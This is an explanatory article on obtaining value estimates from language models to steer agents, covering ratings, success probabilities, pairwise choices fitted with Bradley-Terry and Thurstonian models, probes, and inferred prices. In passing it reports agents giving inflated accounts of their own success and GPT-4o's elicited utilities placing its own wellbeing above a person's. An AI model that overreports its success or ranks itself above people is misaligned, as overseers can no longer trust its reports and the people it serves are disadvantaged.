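# Using Language Model Value Estimates to Guide Agent Decisions in Open-Ended Environments

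## What a value estimate is and why an agent in an unfamiliar environment needs one

A value estimate is a number or ranking, obtained from a language model, of how good a state, action or outcome is. Researchers use these estimates to guide agents, which are programs that observe an environment and act in it, such as game players, robots and software assistants. The estimates matter most when the environment gives the agent little indication of what is worth doing.

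Suppose an agent has to open a locked door in an unfamiliar building and comes across a key in a corridor. Its designers reward it only for opening the door, so nothing distinguishes the key from a chair or a lamp. The agent can learn the difference only by happening to pick up the key, carry it to the door and open it, probably many times. Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) use nearly this example in *Motif* to introduce their method of training agents on a language model's preferences. They point out that a person would pick up the key out of common sense, and that supplying that common sense by hand for every task does not scale.

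In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) tested how much prior knowledge helps people play an unfamiliar game. They built a browser game with a key, a door, ladders, spikes and enemies, and gave each version to 120 people without telling them the goal. Players of the ordinary version finished in 1.8 minutes on average, and nearly all of them reached the key before the door. When the researchers redrew the objects as plain coloured blocks, changing nothing else, the average rose to 4.3 minutes and only 42 of the 120 players reached the key first. When they hid every visual cue about objects, the average was 20 minutes.

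In another version, the researchers drew the dangers as coins and ice cream, and the key and door as spikes and enemies. Players needed 6.1 minutes, longer than when the objects' appearance had no meaning. Prior ideas about what is good save a great deal of time when they match the environment, but they slow an agent down when they don't.

### Rewards, values and utilities

The vocabulary comes mostly from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards. A reward is the number an agent receives at each step and that training pushes it to accumulate. A policy is the rule by which the agent picks an action in each situation. Later rewards usually count for less than immediate ones, so the quantity to maximise is the discounted return, which *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) defines in the standard way. From step $t$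 onwards it is

$$G_t = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k r_{t+k}$$

where $r_{t+k}$ is the reward $k$ steps later and $\gamma$, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1.

A value function gives the return an agent can expect from a state, or from an action in a state (the Q-value). Suppose opening a door gives a reward of 1, the discount factor is 0.9, and the agent is holding the key, ten steps before the reward arrives. If its policy is to walk straight to the door, the state has a value of $0.9^{10}$, or about 0.35. If its policy is to drop the key and never return, the same state has a value of 0. The key itself gives no reward in either case, and an agent new to the environment does not know that the state of holding it can be worth 0.35.

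*Natural Language Reinforcement Learning* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2024) argues that a single number shows how good a state is but not why, and proposes written evaluations instead. Most methods for steering agents still need a number or a ranking at some point, because an agent has to compare options.

A utility function also assigns numbers, but it represents preferences over outcomes. Outcome x gets a higher number than outcome y exactly when x is preferred to y. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) state that these preferences must be complete (any two outcomes can be compared) and transitive (whoever prefers x to y and y to z also prefers x to z). When outcomes are certain, only the order of the numbers matters. Their spacing also matters for gambles, because an expected-utility maximiser values a gamble at the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' utilities.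 A utility function doesn't require steps, rewards or a policy, so it is the natural choice for questions about what someone wants, rather than what will lead to reward from the current state.

An open-ended environment, as a working definition, is a setting with no fixed list of tasks or situations, where the agent keeps meeting things its designers did not foresee. The literature has several other definitions. *Causality in the human niche* (2025) distinguishes open-ended environments from merely complex ones, since a closed system can be very complicated and still never produce anything new. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024) calls a system open-ended if an observer finds what it produces both novel and learnable. *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning* (June 2026) held that no rigorous definition yet existed. Whichever definition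 is used, nobody can write down rewards for situations nobody has thought of, and *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025) notes that in many real settings the reward is unknown or impossible to verify during training.

### Where the values can come from

A designer can write values by hand, but has to foresee what will matter, and the values fail when the agent meets something the designer forgot. An agent can also learn values from demonstrations, from people's comparisons or from its own trial and error. This requires plenty of data from situations like those ahead. Outside that data, the learned function still returns a number, but there is little reason to trust it. Or a designer can elicit values from a language model, which requires a description of the situation in words and a model trained on text about something similar. These values go wrong where the environment differs from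 what people have written about.

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives a well-known example of a case the designer did not anticipate. An engineer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. She trains a system to recognise grass and dirt, and writes a reward based on its output. The robot then meets lava. The recogniser's classification is meaningless, so the reward is arbitrary and the robot may drive straight in. The paper proposes treating the written reward as evidence of what the engineer wanted in the places she had in mind. A robot that reasons this way and plans cautiously steers around the lava because the reward gives no reliable guidance about it.

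That is a real improvement, but it only makes the robot cautious. The robot would presumably be just as wary of an unfamiliar but harmless footbridge. A language model is appealing because people have written a great deal about both lava and footbridges, so its answer can differ between the two.

### Progress and merit

The question "How good is it to take the key?" is ambiguous. One possible answer is a progress estimate, which is how likely a state or action is to lead to a given goal. *VITA* (2025), a method for judging robot tasks from video, estimates progress as a function of an observation and a goal, from 0 at the start of the task to 1 at completion. *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-like Agents* (2026) describes an agent that predicts the outcome of each candidate action and has a language model score how well each predicted outcome satisfies the goal,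 from 0 to 10.

One can also ask a language model to estimate merit, which is how desirable or morally acceptable an outcome is, regardless of the current goal. Mazeika and colleagues did this by showing models two possible states of the world and asking which they preferred.

A progress estimate and a merit estimate may well agree in an empty building. They differ if the key is in a sleeping caretaker's pocket, because taking it brings the agent much closer to opening the door but is theft without permission. The progress estimate won't reflect the theft unless the goal mentions it, and the merit estimate won't help the agent find the door, so an agent that needs both has to ask for each one.

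### Whose values

A merit estimate also reflects someone's values. The designer may want the model's own values, meaning what it prefers when nobody tells it whose preferences to apply, or those of one user or of people in general. Each requires a different question, and a vague prompt can produce an answer to the wrong one.

In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) had twelve models choose between investment portfolios without specifying an attitude to risk. They summarised each model's choices with the formula $V = \mu - \beta R$, where $\mu$ is the expected return in per cent, $R$ is the square of the standard deviation plus the square of the return, and $\beta$ measures aversion to risk. All twelve models were risk averse, with $\beta$ ranging from 0.0031 to 0.0114.

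Suppose a client who barely minds risk, with $\beta = 0.0001$, is choosing between two portfolios. Portfolio A returns 6% with a standard deviation of 10%, and portfolio B returns 12% with a standard deviation of 30%. For the client, A scores 5.99 and B scores 11.90. For Ministral 3, the most risk-averse model in the group, A scores 4.45 and B scores 0.10. If an assistant asks this model which portfolio is better and assumes the client would agree, it will buy A when the client wanted B, even if the model's arithmetic is correct.

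Buchanan and Foster also addressed this problem by retraining a small model towards chosen values of $\beta$, including 0.0001, after which its choices matched the targets closely. But this requires knowing the client's $\beta$ first. *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (2026) notes more generally that agents reflect their users' preferences only imperfectly. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) stress in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* that even a perfectly coherent set of answers could still misdescribe the person.

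"People in general" is also ambiguous because it can refer to what people do or what they ought to do. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) put the same dilemmas to six models in three wordings, which asked what is right, what people do, and what "you" would do. In one dilemma, someone sees their best friend burgling a house. OpenAI's o3-mini answered yes when asked whether it is right to report the friend, but no when asked whether people do. Across all six models, the answers about what "you" would do were close to the answers about what is right. An agent meant to predict its neighbours' behaviour therefore needs a different question from one meant to behave well.

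The same distinction came up in criticism of Delphi, a model trained on 1.75 million human moral judgements, mostly from educated American crowd workers. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), critics objected that Delphi's makers presented it as a future source of moral judgement, when it represented the judgements of a narrow group.

A model's own values can't safely stand in for the average person's either. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) found that models rank wrongs in roughly the same order as people do, but on average treat violations of care and fairness as more serious and violations of loyalty and authority as less serious. A model's values also vary with context. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, placed identical choices inside different writing tasks, such as a news article or a Reddit post.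 The broad ordering of outcomes stayed the same, but the rates at which models traded one outcome against another shifted by a factor of 2.47 at the median. That is a large shift for an agent that has to weigh one harm against another.

### Why judging may be easier than acting

Designers use value estimates to pick the agent's next action, to reward the agent during training, to choose goals where the environment sets none, or to restrain an agent whose reward encourages harmful actions.

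All four assume that a language model is at least a decent judge, and most of the appeal comes from the stronger assumption that it judges better than it acts. Otherwise, one could often just let the model act. Klissarov and colleagues adopt this stronger assumption as a guiding principle. Their language model compares short captions of events in a game and never has to choose actions itself.

As *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) explains, the usual argument that judging is easier than producing is that producing a solution requires finding one among a vast number of candidates, while judging requires looking only at the one in hand. Anyone with a reliable check can also produce solutions by proposing candidates and testing them, so the difference is in how much search each task requires. Selecting by an approximate judgement raises the expected quality of the solution but doesn't guarantee a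 good one.

This applies to values only in part. The exact Q-value of an action under the best possible policy already accounts for everything that follows. An agent that had these values could act perfectly by choosing the action with the highest one, so computing them cannot, in general, be much easier than acting well. With only four possible moves, there is also little search to avoid. But a rough estimate, such as that keys are worth having and lava is not, might be easy to make, and it may be enough to get an agent through its first hours in an unfamiliar building.

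A separate argument for value estimates comes from what researchers call the knowing-doing gap, in which models fail to act on what they know. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) had small and mid-sized models choose repeatedly among buttons with unknown payoffs. The models' written reasoning was correct 87% of the time, but even then, 64% of their actions were to press the best button tried so far. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined three failures in a grid world with a key and a locked door. In each, the model correctly reported that a direction was blocked and then moved that way. If models have the knowledge but fail to act on it, it makes sense to ask them for the knowledge and have another system choose the actions.

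The evidence is suggestive at best. Schmied and colleagues narrowed the gap with further training, so it may be temporary. Okcu and colleagues had to infer their model's values from its behaviour, and the inferred values predicted only 45% of its moves in new states, compared with 25% for random guessing among four moves.

Studies disagree on whether language models are better at judging answers than at producing them. *The Generative AI Paradox on Evaluation* (2024) reported cases where GPT-4 answered a question correctly and then misjudged the same answer. GPT-4 is old, but *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) found newer models about as weak at checking answers as at giving them, on two standard sets of exam and mathematics questions. In contrast, *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) describes models that learned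 to recognise a route visiting every point of a network exactly once but could not produce one.

*The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) offers a partial reconciliation by suggesting that the gap depends on what the model is judging and how much relevant text it has seen. The researchers taught invented facts to eight models, and in every family the models learned to confirm a fact before they could state it. With too little exposure they could do neither, and with enough exposure the gap tended to close. The paper distinguishes such facts from computational problems and from matters of taste, which have no objectively measurable right answer. Merit estimates are probably most like matters of taste, but progress estimates can at least be compared with what happens next.

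The researchers' most troubling result for an agent is that, after they replaced a fact with a new version, the models stated the new version but still confirmed both. If a building's locks were changed, a language model might therefore rate the old key as highly as the new one.

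## Getting a value estimate out of a language model

To estimate the value of holding the key, a designer can ask a language model for a rating, a probability, a price, a comparison or a written opinion. The designer can also read the model's internal activity instead of using its answer. A third option is to have the model write a reward function as code, though the result is closer to hand-written values. These methods need very different numbers of queries and fail in different ways.

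### Ratings

The simplest procedure is to describe a state to the model, ask how promising it is from 1 to 10, and read off the number. This takes one query per state, and new states don't have to be compared with old ones.

The usual problem is that too many states get the same number. If four corridors all get a 7, the scores don't help an agent choose between them. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), GPT-5 rated written answers from 0 to 100, and 67% of pairs tied. The top-rated answer shared its score with at least one other answer 99% of the time.

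The number also depends on how the question is set up. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, had five models judge job application letters rewritten to express opposite cultural traits, such as individualism and collectivism. Switching between four-, five- and six-point scales shifted the ratings significantly for five of the six traits, even after the researchers converted the answers to a common range. Asking for reasons first did so for three. Scores from different prompts are therefore not comparable, so an agent should use the same prompt for every state.

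A designer can get a finer rating from the same query by looking at probabilities. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and it assigns a probability to every candidate before picking one. The weighted rating is

$$v = \sum_k k \, p(k)$$

where $k$ runs over the possible ratings and $p(k)$ is the probability of answering $k$, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. Suppose that for the corridor with the key, the model puts 60% on 7 and 40% on 8, and for an empty corridor it puts 60% on 7 and 40% on 6. The most likely answer is 7 both times, but the weighted ratings are 7.4 and 6.6.

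*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared the two readings on pairs of written answers that people had already judged. The weighted rating was more accurate in 92 of 120 comparisons. With GPT-4o and a nine-point scale, the most likely rating tied 17% of pairs, and the weighted rating picked the better answer in 72% of those. Using a 99-point scale instead raised ties to 20%. *JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) also found that weighted scores usually do better, and that the best score range varies with the judge and the dataset.

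Asking the model to explain itself before rating can make its ratings less accurate. After writing an explanation, the model tends to put most of its probability on one number, so the weighted rating loses the information it got from the spread of probabilities. In Wang and colleagues' tests, weighted scores were more accurate without an explanation in 30 of 40 comparisons. For Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, dropping the explanation raised accuracy from 72.7% to 79.3% on one dataset. The judges were GPT-4o and three small models, so the result may not hold for newer models that reason at length by default.

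An average also doesn't reflect risk. A state that the model rates 9 half the time and 1 half the time averages 5, the same as a state it always rates 5. Wang and colleagues tried subtracting a measure of downside spread, the square root of the average squared shortfall below the mean. This lowers the first state's score to 2.2 and leaves the second at 5. The adjustment improved accuracy only slightly in their tests, but the difference between the two states matters more for an agent walking near lava than for a judge of essays.

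Weighted ratings require token probabilities, which some commercial services don't provide. Without them, one can ask the model the same question many times and average the answers, but this costs many times as much.

### Probabilities of success

A designer can instead ask the model how likely the agent is to open the door from its current state. Unlike a 7 out of 10, a probability has a fixed meaning. If success gives a reward of 1, everything else gives 0 and there is no discounting, the probability of success under the agent's policy is the value function. The designer can also check the answer by counting how often the agent succeeds from that state.

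Such checks show that models are badly overconfident. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) asked agents that had finished a task how likely they were to have succeeded. One agent, based on Google's Gemini, predicted 77% on average and succeeded 22% of the time. Telling the agent to look for bugs in the work tended to give the best-calibrated answers, but some overconfidence remained.

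*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) found overconfidence in all three methods it tested, and concluded that the stated numbers are useful for ranking but need recalibration before they can be used as probabilities. To recalibrate, the designer records stated probabilities alongside real outcomes and replaces each stated value with the success rate observed at that level. In an unfamiliar environment, the agent can use the numbers only for ranking until there are outcomes to record.

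Training can also improve value estimates. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) rewarded an agent for stating confidence that matched its eventual results. On simulated household tasks, the agent learned to recognise earlier which tasks it would fail, and its success rate did not fall. But it did not learn to tell which attempts at the same task would fail, which an agent needs to know when choosing between two corridors.

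### The likelihood of an action's description

If the agent has a fixed list of actions, a designer can write each one as a phrase and compute how probable the model finds that phrase after a prompt such as "To open the door, the next step is to". The score is the sum of the logarithms of the token probabilities:

$$\log P(a) = \sum_t \log p(w_t \mid \text{prompt}, w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})$$

where $w_1, w_2, \dots$ are the tokens of the phrase. The model generates nothing, so it cannot propose an action that doesn't exist, and each action costs one pass through the model.

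The typical error is that an action's score depends on its wording. Suppose every token has a probability of 0.5 and every word is one token. "Take the key" then has a likelihood of 0.125, while "take the small brass key" has a likelihood of 0.031, a quarter as much, even though both describe the same action. Dividing the log-likelihood by the number of tokens fixes this example. Subtracting the phrase's log-likelihood after a neutral prompt corrects for phrases that are common in any context.

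With either correction, the score still measures what a writer would probably put next, which is closer to a policy than to a value. This format may therefore have the same knowing-doing gap that value estimates were supposed to avoid.

### Stated prices

Expressing a value estimate in money gives it a unit. Ford and colleagues describe two ways to ask for such an estimate. An item query asks for the most a user would pay for one item. An offer-pair query presents two items with prices and asks how much the second price would have to change for the user to be indifferent between the two offers.

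Suppose room X costs \$100, room Y costs \$130, and the model estimates that the user would find the two offers equally good if Y cost \$20 more, or \$150. If the value of an offer is the value of the item minus its price, Y is worth \$50 more than X to this user. An agent can weigh that \$50 against other expenses, which it cannot do with a difference of two points on a rating scale.

Each query gives a usable number immediately, but the method relies on the strong assumption that a dollar means the same thing in every answer. In the self-consistency audit described in the next section, Ford and colleagues found that the two kinds of query often give conflicting answers.

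### Values in words and in activations

Feng and colleagues propose a procedure for written evaluations. The agent plays out several short continuations from a state, and a language model summarises what happened. The model then compares the summaries for the candidate actions.

They tested this with GPT-4o mini in two mazes, where scores closer to zero are better. In one maze, the model averaged −27.1 when it chose moves directly, −33.6 (with a wide margin of error) when it used written evaluations without playouts, and −12.2 when it used evaluations based on eight three-step playouts per action. In the other maze, written evaluations helped even without playouts, but helped more with them. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from the playouts, which require many more queries and a simulator or some other way to undo moves.

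The model's knowledge also limits the quality of a written evaluation. On a small version of Breakthrough, an obscure board game, the best of three prompted models identified the side with the advantage 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A small model that Feng and colleagues trained on evaluations from actual play exceeded 85%.

The last format estimates value from the model's internal computation instead of its written answer. As a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers called a hidden state, $h$. A linear readout, or probe, predicts value as a weighted sum of those numbers plus a constant, $v = w \cdot h + b$, with $w$ and $b$ fitted to examples with known values.

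In *Represented but Not Used*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained such probes on three models navigating a five-by-five grid with obstacles. They computed the correct values from the shortest path on the part of the map the agent had seen. In 34% to 58% of the states tested, the probe picked the best move while the model chose a worse one. The reverse happened in less than 2%. In a simulated web shop, where they estimated each click's value from 40 sampled continuations, the corresponding figures were 40% to 44% and 8% to 13%.

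The probe results are stronger evidence for the knowing-doing gap than what models write about their options, because they don't depend on the models' explanations. But the researchers trained the probes on correct values, so the probes could have learned some of the skill themselves. To check this, they looked at states where the agent had to walk around an obstacle. The probe still ranked the moves correctly there, although a simple rule based on straight-line progress fails. This makes it less likely that the probe relies on a trivial shortcut, but it doesn't prove that the model itself uses anything like these values.

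A probe takes almost no compute to run, but it requires access to the model's internals and a supply of known values. An agent in a new environment has no known values until it has gained some experience. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) trains a probe using only final outcomes. The probe's value for each step has to agree with its value for the next, and only the last step's value has to match the actual result. According to the paper, a probe fitted directly to the final result at every step could learn only which questions are easy.

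### Pairwise choices

In a pairwise choice, the model picks one of two options. Mazeika and colleagues labelled the options A and B, asked "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" and required a single-letter answer. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) reused this wording and added a second version that lets the model reason before answering.

Asking a model to compare two answers directly can reveal differences that its ratings miss. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* examined 3,662 pairs of answers that GPT-5 had rated equal although the reference judgement favoured one of them. When asked to compare the two answers directly, GPT-5 picked a winner 97.9% of the time, and its accuracy over all the pairs was 78.5%.

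Comparisons are also easier to distort than ratings. According to *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025), adding irrelevant features that a judge likes flipped about 35% of pairwise preferences, compared with 9% of absolute scores. Ratings may seem more robust partly because they are coarse, since a small shift in the judge's assessment often isn't enough to move a 7 to an 8. The difference still matters when someone else writes the descriptions that the agent reads.

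Asking each pairwise question in both orders makes the data more reliable, because models often favour an option for its position. Mazeika and colleagues offered GPT-4o a choice between \$3,000 and a car, and it answered "A" whichever option came first. It chose the money in both orders when they raised the sum to \$10,000, and the car in both orders when they lowered it to \$1,000. They interpret "always A" as how the model expresses indifference when it has to choose. Averaging over the two orders turns such answers into a 50–50 split, which improved their predictions for a wide range of models.

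That interpretation works for GPT-4o because its choice changed with the stakes, but it doesn't work for every model. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) found that Llama 3.2 3B always took the first option, whatever the options were. Averaging would make this model look indifferent to everything, when it isn't responding to the options at all.

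It also helps to let the model answer "neither". Klissarov and colleagues did this when asking their model to choose between two game events, which reduces noise from answers that would otherwise be guesses. When they fitted a reward to the answers, they counted "neither" as half a vote for each event, which moved the two events' values closer together.

If too many answers are neutral, however, too few remain to fit a ranking. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked 24 models to choose between abstract values such as privacy and truthfulness, and let them answer "equal" or "depends". Depending on the model, 48% to 100% of the answers were neutral. Rankings built from the remaining answers predicted forced choices in concrete dilemmas much better than rankings built from forced answers did. For Llama 3.1 405B, the rank correlation rose from about 0.2 to 0.7. But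 when the researchers also allowed neutral answers in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models, because too few decisions remained.

Finally, the question needs repeating, because a single answer doesn't show how strong the preference is. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that models would pick a winner between answers they had rated almost equally, and then often pick the other one when asked again. Repetition only helps if the model samples its answers instead of always giving the most likely one. Where token probabilities are available, the probability of "A" provides the same information in one query.

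### Fitting a scale to the choices

After these steps the designer has a percentage for each pair, such as "A over B, 80%". The Bradley-Terry model turns the percentages into one number per option. It assumes that option $i$ has a utility $u_i$ and that the chance of choosing it over $j$ depends only on the difference:

$$P(i \text{ over } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(u_i - u_j)}}$$

Equal utilities give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Only the gap between utilities matters, so the zero point is arbitrary.

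Suppose a language model picks A over B 80% of the time, and B over C 70% of the time. Rearranging the formula gives $u_i - u_j = \ln\frac{P}{1-P}$, so A is $\ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39$ above B, and B is $\ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85$ above C. A is therefore about 2.2 above C, and the formula predicts the model will pick A over C 90% of the time.

Suppose the observed figure is 75%. That corresponds to a gap of 1.10, about half of what the other two comparisons imply, so no three utilities can reproduce all three percentages. With equal numbers of answers per pair, the maximum-likelihood fit has gaps of 0.99 and 0.53. It predicts 73%, 63% and 82%, each off by seven points.

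The mismatch could be due to chance. With 20 answers per pair it is only about 1.3 standard errors, but the same mismatch with 200 answers would be about 4, and the designer should look for a cause. Perhaps the model compares A with B on safety and B with C on cost, so the gaps aren't on the same scale. The order A, B, C stays the same either way, so an agent that only needs the best option can still use it. But an agent that has to weigh a chance of getting A against getting B for certain would be relying on gaps that don't exist.

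Another possible cause is that the model's judgement of some options varies more than its judgement of others. The Thurstonian model, which Mazeika and colleagues use, allows for this. It treats the utility of an option as a random draw from a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, so that

$$P(x \text{ over } y) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

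where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If all the variances are equal, this predicts 91% for A over C, nearly the same as Bradley-Terry. If they can differ, it can reproduce the awkward 75%. Means of 0.16, 0 and −0.52 for A, B and C, with standard deviations of 0.19, 0 and 1, give 80%, 70% and 75%. On this account there is nothing inconsistent about the preferences, and C is simply an option whose value the model is very unsure about.

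A good fit proves very little, though, when this many adjustable numbers are fitted to three percentages. The designer can properly test the fitted utilities by checking whether they predict comparisons left out of the fitting.

The other difficulty is the number of queries. There are 124,750 pairs among 500 outcomes, and asking about each pair ten times in each order takes nearly 2.5 million queries, compared with 500 for direct ratings. Mazeika and colleagues reduce this by fitting utilities to a random selection of pairs, then asking about pairs whose estimated utilities are close and whose outcomes have had few comparisons. Close pairs are more informative because utility gaps of 5 and 10 both produce near-certain choices, so 20 answers aren't enough to distinguish them.

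### Utility Engineering

*Utility Engineering* is the largest application of this procedure to merit estimates. Mazeika and colleagues wrote 500 outcomes, ranging from "You receive a kayak" to an asteroid devastating the Earth. They collected choices from 23 models, 18 open and 5 proprietary, and fitted a Thurstonian scale to each model's choices.

The more capable a model was, the better a single utility function described its choices. Circular preferences (x over y, y over z, z over x) fell below 1% for the largest models. Linear probes trained on the models' hidden states also predicted the choices better as models grew, approaching the accuracy of utilities fitted directly to the answers. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the fitting with seven newer models, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.4 mini, on four groups of outcomes. The utilities predicted 94.4% of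 held-out choices on average and at least 88.9% in every case. The next section covers whether models act on these utilities.

The lottery tests are more demanding. Mazeika and colleagues added gambles to the list, such as a 50% chance of \$100 and otherwise nothing, and fitted a utility for each gamble from the model's choices. The more capable the model, the closer these utilities were to those an expected-utility maximiser would assign. This also held for gambles stated without probabilities, such as "A Democrat wins the U.S. presidency in 2028", whose utility came close to the weighted average of the utilities for individual candidates.

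This matters because predicting held-out choices mostly tests the order of the utilities, while the lotteries also test the spacing between them. The researchers counted a prediction as correct if it identified the more frequent choice, so the A, B, C example scores 100% even though every predicted percentage is off by seven points.

Another test used 20 small scenarios in which two starting states led to two final states with different probabilities. The larger the model, the more closely its utilities for the four states resembled a value function, in which starting states are valued for where they are likely to lead. The resemblance largely disappeared when the researchers substituted unrealistic probabilities, such as hard work making a promotion less likely. So a merit estimate of an intermediate state may already include a judgement about progress, based on how the world usually works.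 That could mislead an agent in an environment that works differently, such as a building where keys set off alarms.

The most widely discussed results are the exchange rates, which show how much of one good has the same utility as a given amount of another. To calculate them, the researchers fitted the curve $U(N) = a \ln N + b$ to the utilities of different quantities $N$ of each good, such as lives saved in a particular country. In GPT-4o's estimated utilities, one Japanese life was worth roughly ten American lives, and GPT-4o's own wellbeing was worth more than that of a middle-class American.

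These ratios are very sensitive to the fit. If two curves have the same slope $a$, the exchange rate between them is $e^{(b_1 - b_2)/a}$. With a slope of 0.5, a difference of 1.15 in $b$ gives a rate of 10 to 1, and half that difference gives about 3 to 1. A modest but consistent preference for one country can therefore look like an extreme difference in value.

Khan and colleagues raise the more basic objection that the forced choice may create the preference. They asked GPT-4o to compare lives in 11 countries, presenting every pair in both orders. On a four-point scale with no middle option, some countries came out ahead of others. On a five-point scale with a neutral midpoint, GPT-4o chose "No preference" every time. Their method was simpler than that of Mazeika and colleagues because they averaged the answers instead of deriving exchange rates, but the difference between the two scales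 is still large.

GPT-4o's forced choices appear to show a real but weak tendency, which the neutral option hides and the exchange rates magnify. Averaging over both orders didn't remove the differences between countries, as it would have if the model were only picking A out of habit. "No preference" may be a trained response to a sensitive question, and it doesn't necessarily predict what the model does when it has to allocate something scarce. A designer whose agent can decline to choose should offer that option when eliciting its values, but the tendency matters if the agent will have to choose.

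Researchers also disagree about how stable the utilities are. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, Mazeika and colleagues found high correlations between utilities elicited in seven languages, with different phrasings and labels, and in the middle of long software logs. Khan and colleagues found that reversing the order of the answer options in an opinion survey often moved models' answers by more than the typical difference between countries. The choice of outcomes may explain part of the disagreement. In a list that includes both kayaks and asteroid strikes, the correlation can stay high while the trade-offs between similar goods shift considerably, as Trhlik and colleagues found when they changed the surrounding writing task.

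Mazeika and colleagues also showed that training can change the utilities. They simulated a citizens' assembly by having a language model answer as people with profiles drawn from US census data, then retrained Llama 3.1 8B on the assembly's votes. The model's agreement with the majority vote on held-out questions rose from 73.2% to 90.6%.

### Inferring prices from hotel choices

*Utility Engineering* fits a separate utility for each outcome, so its scale doesn't include a value for a new outcome. If options share features, a designer can instead fit a value for each feature, as Reusens and colleagues did for hotel rooms.

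They described 480 possible rooms using six features and a price between HK\$1,600 and HK\$3,200 a night, and paired them at random into 240 dilemmas. They told each model that it was deciding on behalf of a user and had to answer A or B. Then they fitted a multinomial logit model, which for two options is Bradley-Terry with each utility written as a weighted sum of features (plus a constant for any bias towards A or B). Willingness to pay for a feature is its weight divided by the weight on price, with the sign reversed:

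$$\text{WTP}_k = -\frac{\beta_k}{\beta_{\text{price}}}$$

For Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, a harbour view had a weight of 3.09 and price a weight of −13.25, both on standardised scales. Converting back to the original units gives about HK\$264 a night for the view. The other results, in Hong Kong dollars per night, appear below beside figures for human hotel guests from Masiero and colleagues' 2015 study. Reusens and colleagues use the human figures as a reference point, not as the right answer.

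| Feature | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Human guests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour view | 511 | 116 | 264 | 771 |
| Each floor higher | 8 | 11 | 11 | 22 |
| Club access | 1,874 | 1,349 | 849 | 437 |
| Wine and beer in minibar | 325 | 304 | 165 | 226 |
| Guest smartphone | 1,287 | 377 | 128 | 164 |
| Free cancellation | 1,616 | 712 | 439 | 122 |

All the weights have sensible signs, and the fit explains Gemini's choices very well. But every model valued the view less than the human guests did, and valued club access and free cancellation far more. Some figures are also unstable. When the researchers swapped the two options in every dilemma, GPT-4o's price for the view rose from HK\$116 to HK\$365.

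The price of club access was high partly because the prompt described the club's breakfasts and evening cocktails but gave the other features only a few words each. Removing that description roughly halved its price for all three models. Adding a sentence about sunsets and famous people's boats to the harbour view nearly doubled the view's price for Gemini and more than quadrupled it for the other two. A hotel could exploit this by writing longer descriptions.

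Information about the user changed the prices even more. For a business traveller whose company pays for everything, Gemini's estimated price for club access was HK\$92,562. This probably reflects the formula more than a high valuation of club access. When price hardly affects the choice, $\beta_{\text{price}}$ is close to zero, and dividing by it gives an enormous number. For a student travelling as cheaply as possible, Gemini took the cheaper room every time, so the researchers could not estimate the weights at all. In both cases the model followed its instructions quite literally, and the method failed because there was no trade-off left to measure.

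Where the method works, it needs few queries. Asking about 240 dilemmas in both orders takes 480 queries, and the designer can use the resulting weights to estimate the value of any of the 480 rooms. Comparing every room with every other would involve 114,960 pairs. However, the designer has to list the features in advance and assume that their values add up. That assumption fails if, for example, a harbour view is worth more on the 26th floor than on the 10th.

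### Matching the method to the use

An agent choosing among a handful of actions can compare every pair in both orders, since four actions make six pairs and require only twelve queries. With dozens of actions, it is better to start with weighted ratings and then compare the few highest-rated actions in pairs. The likelihood of an action's description is best used only to narrow down a long fixed list, where a mediocre ranking is good enough.

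Training requires values for millions of states, too many to query the language model about one by one. The usual solution is to collect pairwise choices for a sample of states and train a smaller network to reproduce them, as Klissarov and colleagues did. A linear readout would take even less compute if the agent runs on a model whose internals are accessible, but it can't be trained until there are outcomes to learn from.

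An agent that has to decide whether to continue, give up or ask a person for help needs a probability of success, recalibrated on the agent's own track record. When the agent is deciding whether to spend money, a stated price is adequate for a single unusual purchase. Inferred prices are better if the agent keeps meeting new combinations of familiar features, provided that all the descriptions are about the same length.

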